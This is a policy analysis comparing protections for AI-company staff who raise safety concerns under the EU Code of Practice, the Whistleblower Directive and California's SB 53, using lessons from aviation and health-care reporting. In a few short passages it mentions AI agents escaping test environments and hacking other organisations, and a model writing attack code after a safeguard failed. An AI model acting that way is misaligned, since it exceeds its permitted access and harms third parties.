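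A company-wide average can also hide discomfort among the staff most likely to notice a problem. Suppose an AI company has 2,000 employees, and 1,700 of them (85%) say they are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risk. Sixty employees maintain the model's safeguards, and only 24 of those (40%) are comfortable. The company can truthfully tell the AI Office that 85% of its staff are comfortable, because the 60 people most likely to notice a failed safeguard barely affect the total. The gap between ranks at Commonwealth Bank was smaller than the one in this invented example, but a single figure for the whole bank would have hidden it too.

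Bank supervisors can penalise a bad culture by raising a bank's capital requirement, and the AI Office has no comparable penalty. APRA responded to the inquiry by adding A$1 billion to Commonwealth Bank's minimum capital requirement, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank's Success 'Dulled Senses,' APRA Inquiry Finds* (2018). The bank also gave APRA a legally enforceable undertaking and agreed to a remedial plan, and an outside firm, Promontory, published thirteen reports on its progress. Commonwealth Bank (2021) announced a little over three years later that it had completed the plan, and its chief executive said that the bank now had to show that the changes would last. Completing the plan doesn't prove that middle managers have become more confident, but the process involved far more follow-up than Measure 8.3 provides for.

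The AI Office could ask better questions by requesting separate survey results for the safeguard teams, the age of every open warning about a safeguard, and a sample of tickets in both their original and final wording. It has a reasonable claim to at least some of this under Measure 10.1, since these records show whether a company's risk processes work. A signatory that had never collected the figures would have none to provide, and its lawyers might well have preferred not to collect them.

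## Whether staff who raise concerns need more protection than the Code gives

The Code's only explicit ban on retaliation is one item in a list of examples, and it doesn't cover warnings that stay inside the company. The groups that lobbied over the drafts said little about this. Civil-society groups mostly wanted the Code to cover more kinds of risk, while industry mostly wanted it to stay closer to the AI Act. Whether staff need more protection therefore depends less on that debate than on existing binding law, which gives an engineer in Dublin a lot of protection and one in San Francisco much less.

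### What civil society and industry said about the drafts

Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, made the clearest complaint. She said the safeguards in the third draft were "considerably diluted from the first draft" and its whistleblower protections were "seemingly stripped back". She didn't specify which protections she meant, and she called the draft significant progress overall. Her criticism applies even more to the final text, which lacks the third draft's firm commitment not to retaliate.

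Other groups had different priorities. In CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*, an open letter to Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, 16 organisations and individuals, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, objected that the third draft made it optional to assess risks to fundamental rights and children. The letter does not mention whistleblowers or risk culture. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Centre for Democracy & Technology Europe made the same point about fundamental rights to Euronews (2025). The advocacy group CAIDP came closer to the subject when it complained that companies could choose whether to disclose meaningful information about their governance.

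Two industry papers in the German parliament's lobby register also don't discuss staff who raise concerns. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* argues that parts of that draft went beyond the AI Act and would divert safety engineers into producing redundant documents. It doesn't mention the draft's long commitment on whistleblowing, but it asks the drafters to make all measures and performance indicators as streamlined as possible. When the chairs dropped the indicators, companies may have avoided having to keep the proposed records of internal reports without ever objecting to them specifically.

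*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* also does not discuss whistleblowing or risk culture, but it recommends removing the obligation to track, document and report near misses, because the AI Act covers only confirmed incidents. The final Code partly follows this recommendation by not requiring a report for a near miss alone. The objection is reasonable for reporting but weaker for tracking, because a company that does not track its near misses will struggle to assess and mitigate systemic risk, which Article 55 also requires.

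Industry could have made a similar argument against a firmer ban on retaliation, that a voluntary code need not repeat the protection the Whistleblower Directive already gives people who report breaches of the AI Act. Neither paper makes this argument, and it holds only for the people and problems that the Directive covers.

### What the Whistleblower Directive gives an engineer in Dublin

Suppose the engineer works in Dublin under an Irish contract and believes her company has failed to report a serious incident. Companies with at least 50 employees must have an internal reporting channel, according to the Future of Life Institute's guide to the Directive. Her company must acknowledge her report within seven days and give her feedback within three months. She can also report directly to a public authority, or use both routes at once. The authority has three months to respond, or six in exceptional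 cases.

An employer may not dismiss, demote, transfer or intimidate an employee for reporting a concern, or hold back a promotion. If it demotes her, it has to prove that the demotion had nothing to do with her report. The burden of proof is reversed in this way because she can rarely prove what her manager was thinking. If she wins, she can get her job back with full back pay. The protection also covers colleagues who help her and relatives who might suffer because of her report.

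An employee doesn't have to be right to be protected, as long as she had reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true and showed a breach. This helps when the law is unclear. In September 2026, for example, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", but the law didn't make clear whether the incident was serious enough to require one. An employee who had complained about the missing report could probably have shown reasonable grounds, even if the Commission later decided that no report was required.

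The Directive also has clearer rules on going to the press than the Code, whose item on "publishing" is ambiguous. The engineer can go public if she has already reported the breach and nobody has taken appropriate action in time. She can skip that step if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger, such as a risk of physical harm. She can also skip it if she has reason to fear retaliation for reporting to the authority, or collusion between the authority and her company. If she reports to the authority on 1 March and hears nothing by 1 June, she can in principle talk to a newspaper. But member states have implemented these rules differently, and often treat going public as a last resort.

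### Article 87 and the national laws behind it

Article 87 of the AI Act is a single sentence that applies the Directive to "the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of people who report them. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons* reproduces the text.

Article 87 has applied since 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendments postponed many other provisions, but Massa, Grech and Scicluna, of the law firm WH Partners, confirm that the Act's supervision and enforcement provisions took effect on that date. FaceUp, which sells whistleblowing software, lists the same date for Article 87 alongside the postponed dates for high-risk systems. Pingen (2026) explains in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* that people who reported breaches of the AI Act before 2 August 2026 had to rely mainly on confidentiality.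 The Directive covered them only if the problem also fell under an area such as product safety or data protection.

The Directive works through national laws, which vary in quality. Every member state had adopted one by July 2025, but the Commission had not yet confirmed that they all met the Directive's standards. In 2024, it had reported that several needed improvement, including in the breaches they cover and their protections against retaliation. The Future of Life Institute also warned that some countries might be slow to add the AI Act to their laws. An engineer in such a country would still have a good argument under Article 87, but she might have to make it after losing her job.

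### Dangers, contracts and contractors

Unlike the Code's non-retaliation item, the Directive doesn't cover dangers that break no rule. This difference matters less at a company with a systemic-risk model, because Article 55 requires the company to assess and mitigate systemic risks and to secure the model. A serious danger that the company ignores is therefore probably also a breach. The Future of Life Institute gives the example of an employee who reports that such a model has inadequate cybersecurity.

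The gap remains if the company has assessed a danger properly and decided to accept it. An employee who considers that decision reckless may have no breach to report. It is also unclear whether the Directive covers risks from models that a company uses only internally. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers also disagreed about the AI Act's reach after OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had hacked other companies.

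The Directive covers contractors, subcontractors and suppliers as well as employees, job applicants and former staff. An outside tester who attacks a model to find its weaknesses therefore has much the same protection as a permanent employee.

The larger gap concerns staff outside the EU. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Directive covers people who work in the EU under a foreign contract or abroad under an EU contract, but not people who work in California under a Californian contract. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, so the Directive probably leaves out many of the people who would be the first to notice a failed safeguard.

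Confidentiality agreements are less of an obstacle within the EU. Under Article 24 of the Directive, employees can't sign away their rights as whistleblowers. They may disclose trade secrets if this is necessary to reveal a breach and serves the public interest. The engineer could therefore send the AI Office the part of the safeguard's design that explains the failure, but she would be unwise to send the whole codebase. The Code gives her less to rely on, because its seventh example doesn't mention confidentiality agreements.

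### The AI Office's own channel

The Commission opened a whistleblower channel at the AI Office on 24 November 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025). The chairs of the Code had recommended such a channel four months earlier. Anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models can use it, including contractors, shareholders and board members. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names.

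The Office promises to confirm receipt of a report within seven working days, tell the whistleblower within fourteen working days whether it is competent to handle the case, and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Only three members of staff receive the reports, and they need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, supports insiders at AI companies and advised the Office on the channel's policies, so it isn't a neutral judge. It acknowledges that it can't verify these protections in practice.

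The Office also accepts complaints from the general public, but that route is much less useful to staff. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that complainants must identify themselves and can't use it for the obligations on general-purpose models in Articles 53 to 55. An engineer who wants to flag a missing incident report should use the whistleblower channel.

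The European Commission appears to have published no figures on how many people have used its whistleblower channel, and its public page about the channel, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, gives none. A low number would be hard to interpret anyway, since it could mean that companies behave well, that staff don't know about the channel or that they don't trust it.

The channel could still be valuable, because the AI Office otherwise depends heavily on what companies tell it. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November 2026 The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, since the most demanding obligations rest on self-declarations. They gave the examples of computing power and evaluation results, which outside experts can check if they have enough access. But if a manager asked an engineer to phone instead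 of writing, the Office would have to hear about it from somebody who was there, because nobody can check that from outside.

### What California's SB 53 does differently

California protects some of the people the Directive misses. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations. It places further duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed xAI and OpenAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, with only OpenAI above that revenue threshold. That list is probably out of date, because companies have released many new flagship models since.

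Any employee can report a violation of SB 53, such as a company's failure to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days or to follow its own published safety framework. A narrower group of "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, can also report dangers that break no law. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this group could include anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team, and that a court may have to decide.

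| | Measure 8.3 of the Code | Whistleblower Directive | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection? | Anyone with information from work for the signatory | Staff, contractors, suppliers, applicants and former staff with a link to the EU | Employees, but probably not contractors |
| For reporting what? | Systemic risks from the company's models | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Violations of SB 53, and for covered employees also catastrophic risks |
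| Does it cover internal warnings? | No | Yes | Yes, to a superior or to someone who can investigate |
| Does it cover going to the press? | Unclear | Yes, under conditions | Not explicitly |
| What if the company retaliates? | Its claim to follow the Code becomes weaker | It must disprove the link; the employee can get her job back | The employee can sue; the state can fine it up to $10,000 |

SB 53 is in some respects stronger than anything in Europe. The statute's text on FindLaw bars a frontier developer from adopting any contract or policy that prevents covered employees from making protected reports. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report,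 and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter.

But SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. The risk has to involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It also has to arise in one of three ways: the model helps someone create or release a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. A cyberattack that a criminal directs with the model's help doesn't count, however large it is. The $10,000 fine is trivial for a company with half a billion dollars in revenue, although a lawsuit could cost it far more.

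Congress has not filled these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025. It would prohibit employers from punishing people who report AI security vulnerabilities or AI violations. In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by his office, Grassley argues that the restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements AI companies allegedly use deter staff from going to the federal government. Twenty-two groups have backed the bill. But in June 2026, *S. 1792* on the bill tracker Legisletter still showed no action since the Senate referred the bill to a committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

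### A researcher in California and a missing near miss

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco works under a Californian contract for a company that has signed the Code and counts as a large developer under SB 53. She finds in the logs that a safeguard failed and the model wrote working attack code for a criminal. A customer's firewall stopped the attack. She looks for the event in the company's near-miss records and can't find it. Somebody may have decided not to record it, or it may be in a system she can't see.

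It isn't clear that anyone has broken the AI Act. Nobody suffered harm, so the company had no serious incident to document under Article 55(1)(c). The Code does expect signatories to consider near misses when they identify systemic risks, so she could argue that the company isn't assessing its risks properly. One missing record is weak evidence of that, but thirty would be much stronger.

She can tell the AI Office all this anonymously, since its channel is open to people outside the EU. But the Directive won't protect her if the company works out who she is, as AIWI acknowledges. The Code's seventh example covers her wherever she works. However, she would be relying on her employer's voluntary promise, and she probably couldn't sue over it in California.

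SB 53 doesn't clearly help her either. A criminal directed the attack, so it falls outside the definition of a catastrophic risk, and it caused no harm, so it wasn't a critical safety incident. Her legal protection may depend on whether her employer chose to promise, in its published framework, to record near misses. Large developers must follow their frameworks, so if the company made that promise, the missing record may violate SB 53, and any employee can report such a violation.

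Her protection also depends on whom she tells. SB 53's whistleblower section covers reports to California's Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but doesn't mention the AI Office. California's general whistleblower law protects reports to "a government or law enforcement agency", but a court would have to decide whether that includes a foreign regulator. AIWI adds that she might have separate protection through the US Securities and Exchange Commission if the company had materially misled its shareholders, though she would have to follow a different procedure.

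Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* suggests that American insiders might take their concerns to Europe if there is no expert authority at home to report to. However, the California Attorney General's office has announced that it is hiring an AI expert.

If she uses the company's anonymous channel first, she may not be protected from retaliation. She can use it if she believes in good faith that something is wrong, but the ban on retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe" it, which is harder to show. A researcher who only suspects that a record is missing could meet the first test and fail the second. The Institute for Law & AI notes that companies aren't explicitly barred from trying to identify people who use the channel, and if only a few employees can use it, that may not be difficult.

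### How far this protection reaches legal filtering

Whistleblower law protects the person who gives a warning, but it does little to ensure that the company records the warning in her words and passes it to the people who can fix the problem.

The formal channels are a partial exception. Article 18 of the Directive requires companies to keep a record of every report they receive, and the quarterly reports under SB 53 should show directors the warnings themselves. The monthly updates also let an employee notice if the company is investigating something much vaguer than what she reported. But most warnings are tickets, chat messages and remarks to a manager, and few engineers think of themselves as whistleblowers when they report a bug. The Institute for Law & AI also points out that SB 53 doesn't specify who should run the formal channel, and that staff may hesitate to use one run by in-house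 lawyers, whose duty is to the company.

Better protection can still discourage filtering by making it riskier. In the earlier invented calculation, a written ticket became cheaper for the company than a phone call once the chance of the Commission discovering the call exceeded about 8%. Suppose three people know about the call, and each independently has a 3% chance of telling the AI Office. The chance that at least one of them does is about 8.7%, just enough to make the ticket cheaper. If only two people know, the chance falls to 5.9%, and the phone call is cheaper again. Protecting whistleblowers therefore gives companies a reason to write warnings down, but also a reason to invite fewer people to the call, as breach lawyers already do.

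The Directive might cover a report about the filtering itself. According to the Future of Life Institute, it protects people who report attempts to get around the law as well as outright breaches. A standing instruction to keep suspicions out of writing, so that the company never "becomes aware" of an incident, looks like such an attempt. But the Directive doesn't override lawyer-client confidentiality. If outside counsel gave the instruction by email, the engineer in Dublin could lose her protection by forwarding it. She would be safer reporting what happened to the safeguard and what she had originally written about it.

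Filtering can also weaken the protection. The employer has to explain a demotion only if the engineer can show that she raised a concern. If her manager asked her to raise it by phone, she may have no evidence that she did, other than her own dated note. The Future of Life Institute advises potential whistleblowers to keep a timeline of their attempts to raise a problem internally, but warns that removing company files inappropriately could undermine their protection.

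## What aviation and health care show about protecting reporters

The two views of the Code differ on whether protecting reporters is enough to keep warnings coming once reporting is compulsory. Aviation offers the best evidence, because pilots and air traffic controllers must report even their own mistakes, and European law limits the use of those reports against them. Fear clearly suppresses reporting in aviation, and legal protection probably restores much of it. But most of the evidence concerns people who fear for their licences or jobs, whereas legal filtering comes from a company's fear of fines and lawsuits.

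### How the EU's aviation rule works

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which has applied since November 2015, requires individual pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, aircraft designers and ground staff to report certain safety events within 72 hours of becoming aware of them. Their organisation then has 72 hours to pass the details to a national authority or to the EU's aviation safety agency. The rule covers anything that could endanger an aircraft or a person if left uncorrected, even if nobody has been harmed. Staff can report any other hazard they notice through a voluntary channel.

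If a similar rule covered the engineer and she found the suspicious code at 3 p.m. on a Wednesday, she would have to report it by 3 p.m. on Saturday, so her manager couldn't make her spend a week reproducing the result first. Her report would go to people the company had designated to handle reports independently. They would have to keep her identity confidential and try to prevent anyone from using the report for purposes other than safety. The Regulation doesn't expressly bar lawyers from this role, but it would be hard to argue that a lawyer who edited her report to limit the company's liability was handling it independently.

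The Regulation protects both the person who reports and anyone the report mentions:

- National authorities may not bring proceedings over inadvertent breaches of the law that they learn about only through a report, unless national criminal law provides otherwise.
- If disciplinary or administrative proceedings go ahead anyway, nobody may use information from the report against these people.
- Their employer may not penalise them because of what the report contains.

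These protections don't cover wilful misconduct. They also don't cover someone who shows a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" and fails profoundly in their professional responsibility, if this causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. An engineer who misconfigured a safeguard by mistake would keep her protection under such a rule, but one who switched it off to meet a launch date, knowing that criminals were already exploiting the model, probably would not.

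The exceptions should affect few people. In his foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), the psychologist James Reason wrote that aviation organisations which had tried to make this distinction judged only around 10% of the actions behind bad events culpable.

Every organisation must also adopt internal rules on just culture, after consulting its staff representatives. Each member state must designate a body that staff can complain to if their employer breaks the rules on protection. The Code doesn't provide for internal rules of this kind or for a body to hear complaints.

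A less prominent provision, more relevant to legal filtering than any of these, requires organisations to have processes for checking the quality of their data, notably whether the report in their database is consistent with the information they first collected. If an AI company had to do this, someone would have to notice that "our model wrote this" had become "origin under review". The European Parliament and Council also require organisations to tell their staff regularly what they have done in response to reports, so the person who wrote a warning has some chance of finding out that nothing was done about it.

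### Danish air traffic control before and after 2001

Denmark had tried a stronger version of this more than a decade earlier, after a sharp drop in reporting. In 1997, freedom-of-information law forced the Danish aviation authority to reveal the contents of reports it had received. Airlines and other operators complained, and by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Occurrence Reporting in Denmark*, a presentation by an official at the authority (Christensen, 2007).

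Air traffic controllers weren't reporting losses of separation, in which aircraft come too close together, because they feared sanctions, especially if they were partly at fault. In 2000, the chairman of their association explained the problem on national television, and a parliamentary committee took it up.

Denmark's parliament changed the law in 2001. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, an article in an online aviation safety library, describes the new system. Controllers and pilots who report an incident within 72 hours cannot be prosecuted or disciplined for it, unless it involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Anyone who fails to report can be fined, and breaching the confidentiality of a report is also an offence. The reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

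The design makes silence risky. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller has immunity only if he has reported it too. He can't know whether the pilot will report it, so his safest choice is to report it himself.

Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who headed incident investigation at Naviair, the Danish air traffic control provider, described the change in a paper for a NASA workshop, published in the proceedings compiled by Hayhurst and Holloway (2003), *Second Workshop on the Investigation and Reporting of Incidents and Accidents*. The Global Aviation Information Network drew on his account for its figures on controllers. The figures for pilots come from *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper the Danish government gave to an international conference.

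| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| All controllers' reports | 15 in the previous year | 980 in the first year |
| Controllers' reports of losses of separation | 15 in the previous year | 40 to 50 in the first year |
| Pilots' reports on flight operations | No total given | Up by more than 75% |

The rise from 15 to 980 reports exaggerates the effect of the protection. All 15 of the earlier reports seem to have concerned losses of separation, while the 980 also included events such as equipment failures and deviations from procedure, which controllers now had to report. It is fairer to compare only the reports of losses of separation, which controllers had been afraid to file. These roughly tripled, which is still a large increase.

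Reporting also stayed high in later years. The authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, and Christensen put the average at about 3,700 a year up to March 2007.

But these figures do not show how much of the rise came from the immunity. Reporting had previously been voluntary, and Denmark introduced the duty to report and the immunity together, with no comparison group of controllers who had only the duty. Naviair also sent every controller a letter, ran an extensive briefing campaign, introduced electronic forms and set up a new department with six investigators and recording specialists. Some controllers may have reported because it had become easy, or because they could now be fined for not reporting.

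The falls in reporting are in some ways better evidence that fear matters. The Danish fall after 1997 followed a loss of confidentiality, and there is no sign that the duty to report had changed. Reporting also fell in the Netherlands. In 1998, a Delta Air Lines crew abandoned a take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport when they saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. Prosecutors took three controllers to court, which found them partly to blame but didn't punish them. Controllers' reports then fell by 50%, according to the aviation journalist Julian Moxon. Each fall followed a specific event that gave people a new reason to keep quiet, though neither case is a controlled study.

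The Danish fall is also aviation's closest parallel to legal filtering. The operators were upset that outsiders could read their reports, and lawyers in the American data-breach study avoided written findings for the same reason. A signatory that expects its incident reports to end up in a newspaper or a Californian courtroom has a similar reason to write less.

### Whether a promise can do the work of a law

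The Code relies on companies' promises rather than legal immunity. Aviation regulators have also tried promises, and the case studies in the Global Aviation Information Network's report include two examples.

Britain's Civil Aviation Authority gave an assurance that its policy was not to bring proceedings over inadvertent breaches it learned of only through reports, except in cases of gross negligence. The wording is very close to the rule that later became EU law, but a policy is easier to change than a law. The case study gives no figures on whether reporting rose.

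New Zealand's regulator was more open about the limits of its approach. Reporting was mandatory there, and aviation rules already prevented prosecutors from using the reports except in special circumstances, such as when someone had caused "unnecessary danger". For four years, the regulator had used its discretion to reserve enforcement for reckless behaviour. But carelessness was still an offence under the Act. The regulator thought this was why many people in the industry hesitated to report, and that it couldn't fully convince them until the law changed. This is the regulator's opinion, not a measurement, but it had little reason to understate how much people trusted it.

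Staff may trust a company's promise of protection less than a regulator's, because the company employs them. Many of Commonwealth Bank's middle managers doubted its promise, even though the inquiry found no case in which the bank had broken it. But a company can show staff that it keeps its promise, for example by thanking an engineer who admits that she misconfigured a safeguard. No good study compares the two approaches. A promise probably works where people already trust whoever made it, and a law is likely to matter most where that trust is missing.

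Even binding protection depends on member states and organisations carrying it out. In its 2020 review of Regulation 376/2014, *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council*, the European Commission found that 11 member states had failed to designate the body that is supposed to enforce the just-culture rules. It opened legal proceedings over these failures. It also couldn't establish whether all organisations had adopted the required internal rules, nearly five years after the Regulation began to apply.

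### More reports, and perhaps more safety

The number of reports reaching the EU's central database each year still rose from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019, an increase of about 45%. This can't all be due to the protection of reporters, because air traffic was growing and some organisations had to set up reporting systems for the first time. Most member states also didn't separate mandatory from voluntary reports in their databases. But an earlier directive had already required member states to have mandatory reporting systems, so the rise wasn't simply the effect of making reporting compulsory for the first time.

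It is harder to say whether flying became safer as a result. The European Commission reported that accidents fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights after the Regulation took effect, and a statistical estimate suggested that the rate would otherwise have stayed constant. However, the Commission acknowledged that it couldn't predict with certainty what would have happened without the Regulation, or separate the effect of reporting from everything else that makes aviation safe. It therefore concluded only that the Regulation had "likely" made some contribution.

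Some member states complained that collecting and processing reports took so much work that they had little time to analyse them. An AI company that told its staff to log every safeguard failure could easily have the same problem, particularly if it did not hire people to read the logs.

A smaller Danish example shows how reports can lead to a specific improvement. Reports under the new system revealed many cases in which aircraft or vehicles had strayed onto a runway or nearly done so, and the authority ran a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Reported runway incursions involving Danish private aviation rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell every year to 9 in 2006. The initial rise may simply mean that the campaign taught pilots to report incursions. The later fall could mean that pilots made fewer mistakes or that they lost interest in reporting them. Fewer mistakes is the more likely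 explanation, because total reports to the authority didn't collapse in the same period.

### What English health care adds

Health care offers a rough way to look at a duty to report without any accompanying change in immunity. In June 2010, hospitals and other parts of the National Health Service in England had to start reporting deaths connected to patient-safety incidents. Reports of incidents that caused no, low or moderate harm stayed voluntary. *Patient-Safety-Related Hospital Deaths in England*, a study from a research programme at Imperial College London, gives the number of reports in the quarter when the duty began and in the same quarter two years later:

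| | April to June 2010 | April to June 2012 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incident reports | 278,279 | 325,714 | 17% |
| Reported deaths | 698 | 912 | 30% |

The duty might explain less than half of the increase of 214 reports of deaths per quarter. Reports in general rose by 17%, and most of these were presumably still voluntary. If reports of deaths had grown at the same rate, there would have been about 817 per quarter in 2012. That leaves roughly 95 additional reports per quarter that the duty might explain.

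Even this estimate is crude. Staff may have different reasons for reporting a death than for reporting a minor mistake, hospitals may have had more deaths to report, and the duty already applied in June 2010, the last month of the first quarter. The figures suggest that a duty can increase reporting somewhat, but they don't show whether protecting staff would have increased it further or whether patients became safer.

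Staff may also report very few incidents overall, even when they have a duty to report some of them. In English general practice, staff must report incidents that cause severe harm, and the health-care regulator advises them to report all others, including near misses. Yet the national database showed only 8,383 general practice incidents between October 2016 and September 2017, about one per practice, according to *Is the future of general practice safe for patients?*. The average practice very likely had more than one incident or near miss that year. In interviews, primary care staff in London said they lacked the time to report and saw few benefits in it.

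People also stay quiet when reporting takes too much effort or seems to change nothing. An engineer at an AI company who doesn't expect to be punished may still not open a ticket, because the form takes forty minutes and nothing happened the last time she filled it in. To avoid this, Naviair's investigators told controllers when they had received a report and when they had finished analysing it, and controllers met twice a year to discuss the findings. The Code's example about acting appropriately on internal reports also encourages follow-up but doesn't require feedback to the person who reported.

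### How the Code's conditions differ from aviation's

The Danish results came from a particular arrangement, and the AI Act and the Code reproduce only parts of it.

| | Denmark's law of 2001 | Regulation 376/2014 | The AI Act and the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to report? | Individual professionals and certified airports | Individual professionals, then their organisations | The company |
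| Who receives the reports? | The aviation regulator and, in air traffic control, Naviair's investigators | Independent staff in the organisation, then a national authority or the EU agency | The AI Office |
| Can the recipient use a report to punish? | Not the person who reported, with exceptions | Only in exceptional cases | Yes, the Commission can use it when it considers a fine |
| Whom does the protection cover? | The person who reported | The person who reported and people the report mentions | Individuals who go outside the company, through an example in the Code |
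| What do they have to report? | Events on a list for each profession | Events on a detailed EU list | Incidents that led to a serious harm |

The AI Office both receives incident reports and helps enforce the Act, which looks like a flaw. The Global Aviation Information Network advised that the people who collect and analyse reports should be separate from those who can impose sanctions. Norway has a similar arrangement in health care. According to *Adverse event reporting in healthcare*, one authority supervises providers and investigates malpractice, while a different body also investigates serious incidents.

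But Denmark's aviation authority was also a regulator, and reporting still rose. Regulation 376/2014 also allows member states to choose their civil aviation authority as the body that receives reports. These systems share a legal limit on how the recipient can use a report. If a similar limit applied to the AI Office, it could receive reports and enforce the Act without deterring companies from reporting. Neither Article 55 nor the Code currently contains such a limit, because the recital on admissions of wrongdoing doesn't bind the Commission.

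Aviation's reporting rules mostly protect individuals, while the AI Act fines companies, and this difference is harder to overcome. A Danish air traffic controller kept quiet because he might lose his licence or face prosecution. Giving the engineer similar immunity would leave her company's lawyers as worried about fines as before.

The general ban in Regulation 376/2014 on using reports "to attribute blame or liability" isn't limited to the liability of individuals, so an airline could argue that it is protected too. However, the recitals explain the protection mainly in terms of employees, and they leave third parties free to sue under national law. A passenger can therefore still claim compensation, just as a Californian customer could sue an AI company whatever the AI Office had agreed to.

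In the earlier invented calculation, the phone call was cheaper than a written ticket because the ticket raised the possible fine. A rule protecting companies could change that. Suppose the Commission couldn't use an internal warning to increase a fine as long as the company had reported the incident on time. The expected fine would then be EUR 0.4 million with or without the ticket. Writing the ticket would become the cheaper choice, because it saves EUR 0.5 million by making another incident less likely.

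There are good reasons not to copy aviation too closely. Most people would forgive a tired controller more readily than a company with billions in revenue. Unlike a controller who lets two aircraft come too close together, a company may also gain a great deal by releasing a model before its safeguards are ready. If reporting on time removed the fine altogether, a company could launch recklessly and then report to escape it. Denmark's arrangement partly avoided this problem by excluding gross negligence and fining people who failed to report. A rule for AI companies would need similar limits, and the Commission would have to decide what gross negligence means for a model that nobody fully understands.

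Aviation's definitions would also be difficult to copy. Danish controllers had a list of events to report, many of them easy to recognise, such as an unauthorised entry onto a runway. Health systems vary more. *Adverse event reporting in healthcare* describes how Poland and Hungary base the duty mainly on the type of event and Norway on its severity, while Denmark and several other countries let staff report almost anything that might affect patient safety. The AI Act's duty resembles Norway's because it depends on how serious the harm was. This keeps the number of reports to the AI Office manageable, but the engineer can't tell from the logs alone whether an event is reportable. A list of specific events, such as "a cyber safeguard failed to trigger on a request for working attack code", would give her a clearer answer and her company's lawyers less room to dispute it.

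Confidentiality would also be weaker. The European Commission found that readers could sometimes identify the people involved from the circumstances described in an anonymised report, especially in smaller organisations. Denmark had more than 6,000 licence holders, while the team maintaining a particular safeguard might have a dozen members. The AI Office would know which company it was dealing with, and the company's managers could probably guess who had written about the gap in January.

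Finally, a controller who says nothing about a near collision knows that two flight crews may have noticed it and that the radar recorded it. The engineer's manager has less reason to worry about witnesses. The customer knows that someone broke into its network, but it may be unable to tell that the model wrote the code, and the company owns the logs that could show this.

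## What the signatories and the AI Office have done

There is little public evidence on whether the Code has made it easier for staff at AI companies to raise concerns. There is more evidence on incidents, because in 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. The AI Office learned of some of these cases from the companies and of others from the press.

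### What outsiders can see of Commitment 8

The AI Office gets each signatory's full Framework, but the public may see much less. Under Measure 10.2 of the Code, a signatory has to publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and it can omit sensitive commercial information. For example, a published summary could name a chief risk officer but leave out the fact that lawyers see every warning first.

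The Code doesn't require signatories to publish their survey results or say how often staff use their reporting channels. Outsiders can most easily check whether a company has put its whistleblower policy on its website, which is one of the examples in Measure 8.3. But as Commonwealth Bank found, a public policy doesn't necessarily convince staff.

Companies also describe their own compliance. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI outlined how its safety, security and transparency work aligns with the Code. The AI Office can hold a company to statements like these, but they can't show whether an engineer who reports a failed safeguard gets a fair hearing.

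The Future of Life Institute has attempted an independent comparison in its index of AI companies' safety practices. The index cites Measure 8.3's example about informing workers of the whistleblower policy and lists publicly known disputes with staff up to late 2025. Four of the eight companies it covers have signed the Safety and Security chapter. The table leaves out Alibaba, whose main case dates from 2021.

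| Company | Signed the chapter? | Record up to summer 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024 | No known case |
| OpenAI | Yes | Resignations over safety; disputes over non-disparagement clauses and clawing back equity | No known case |
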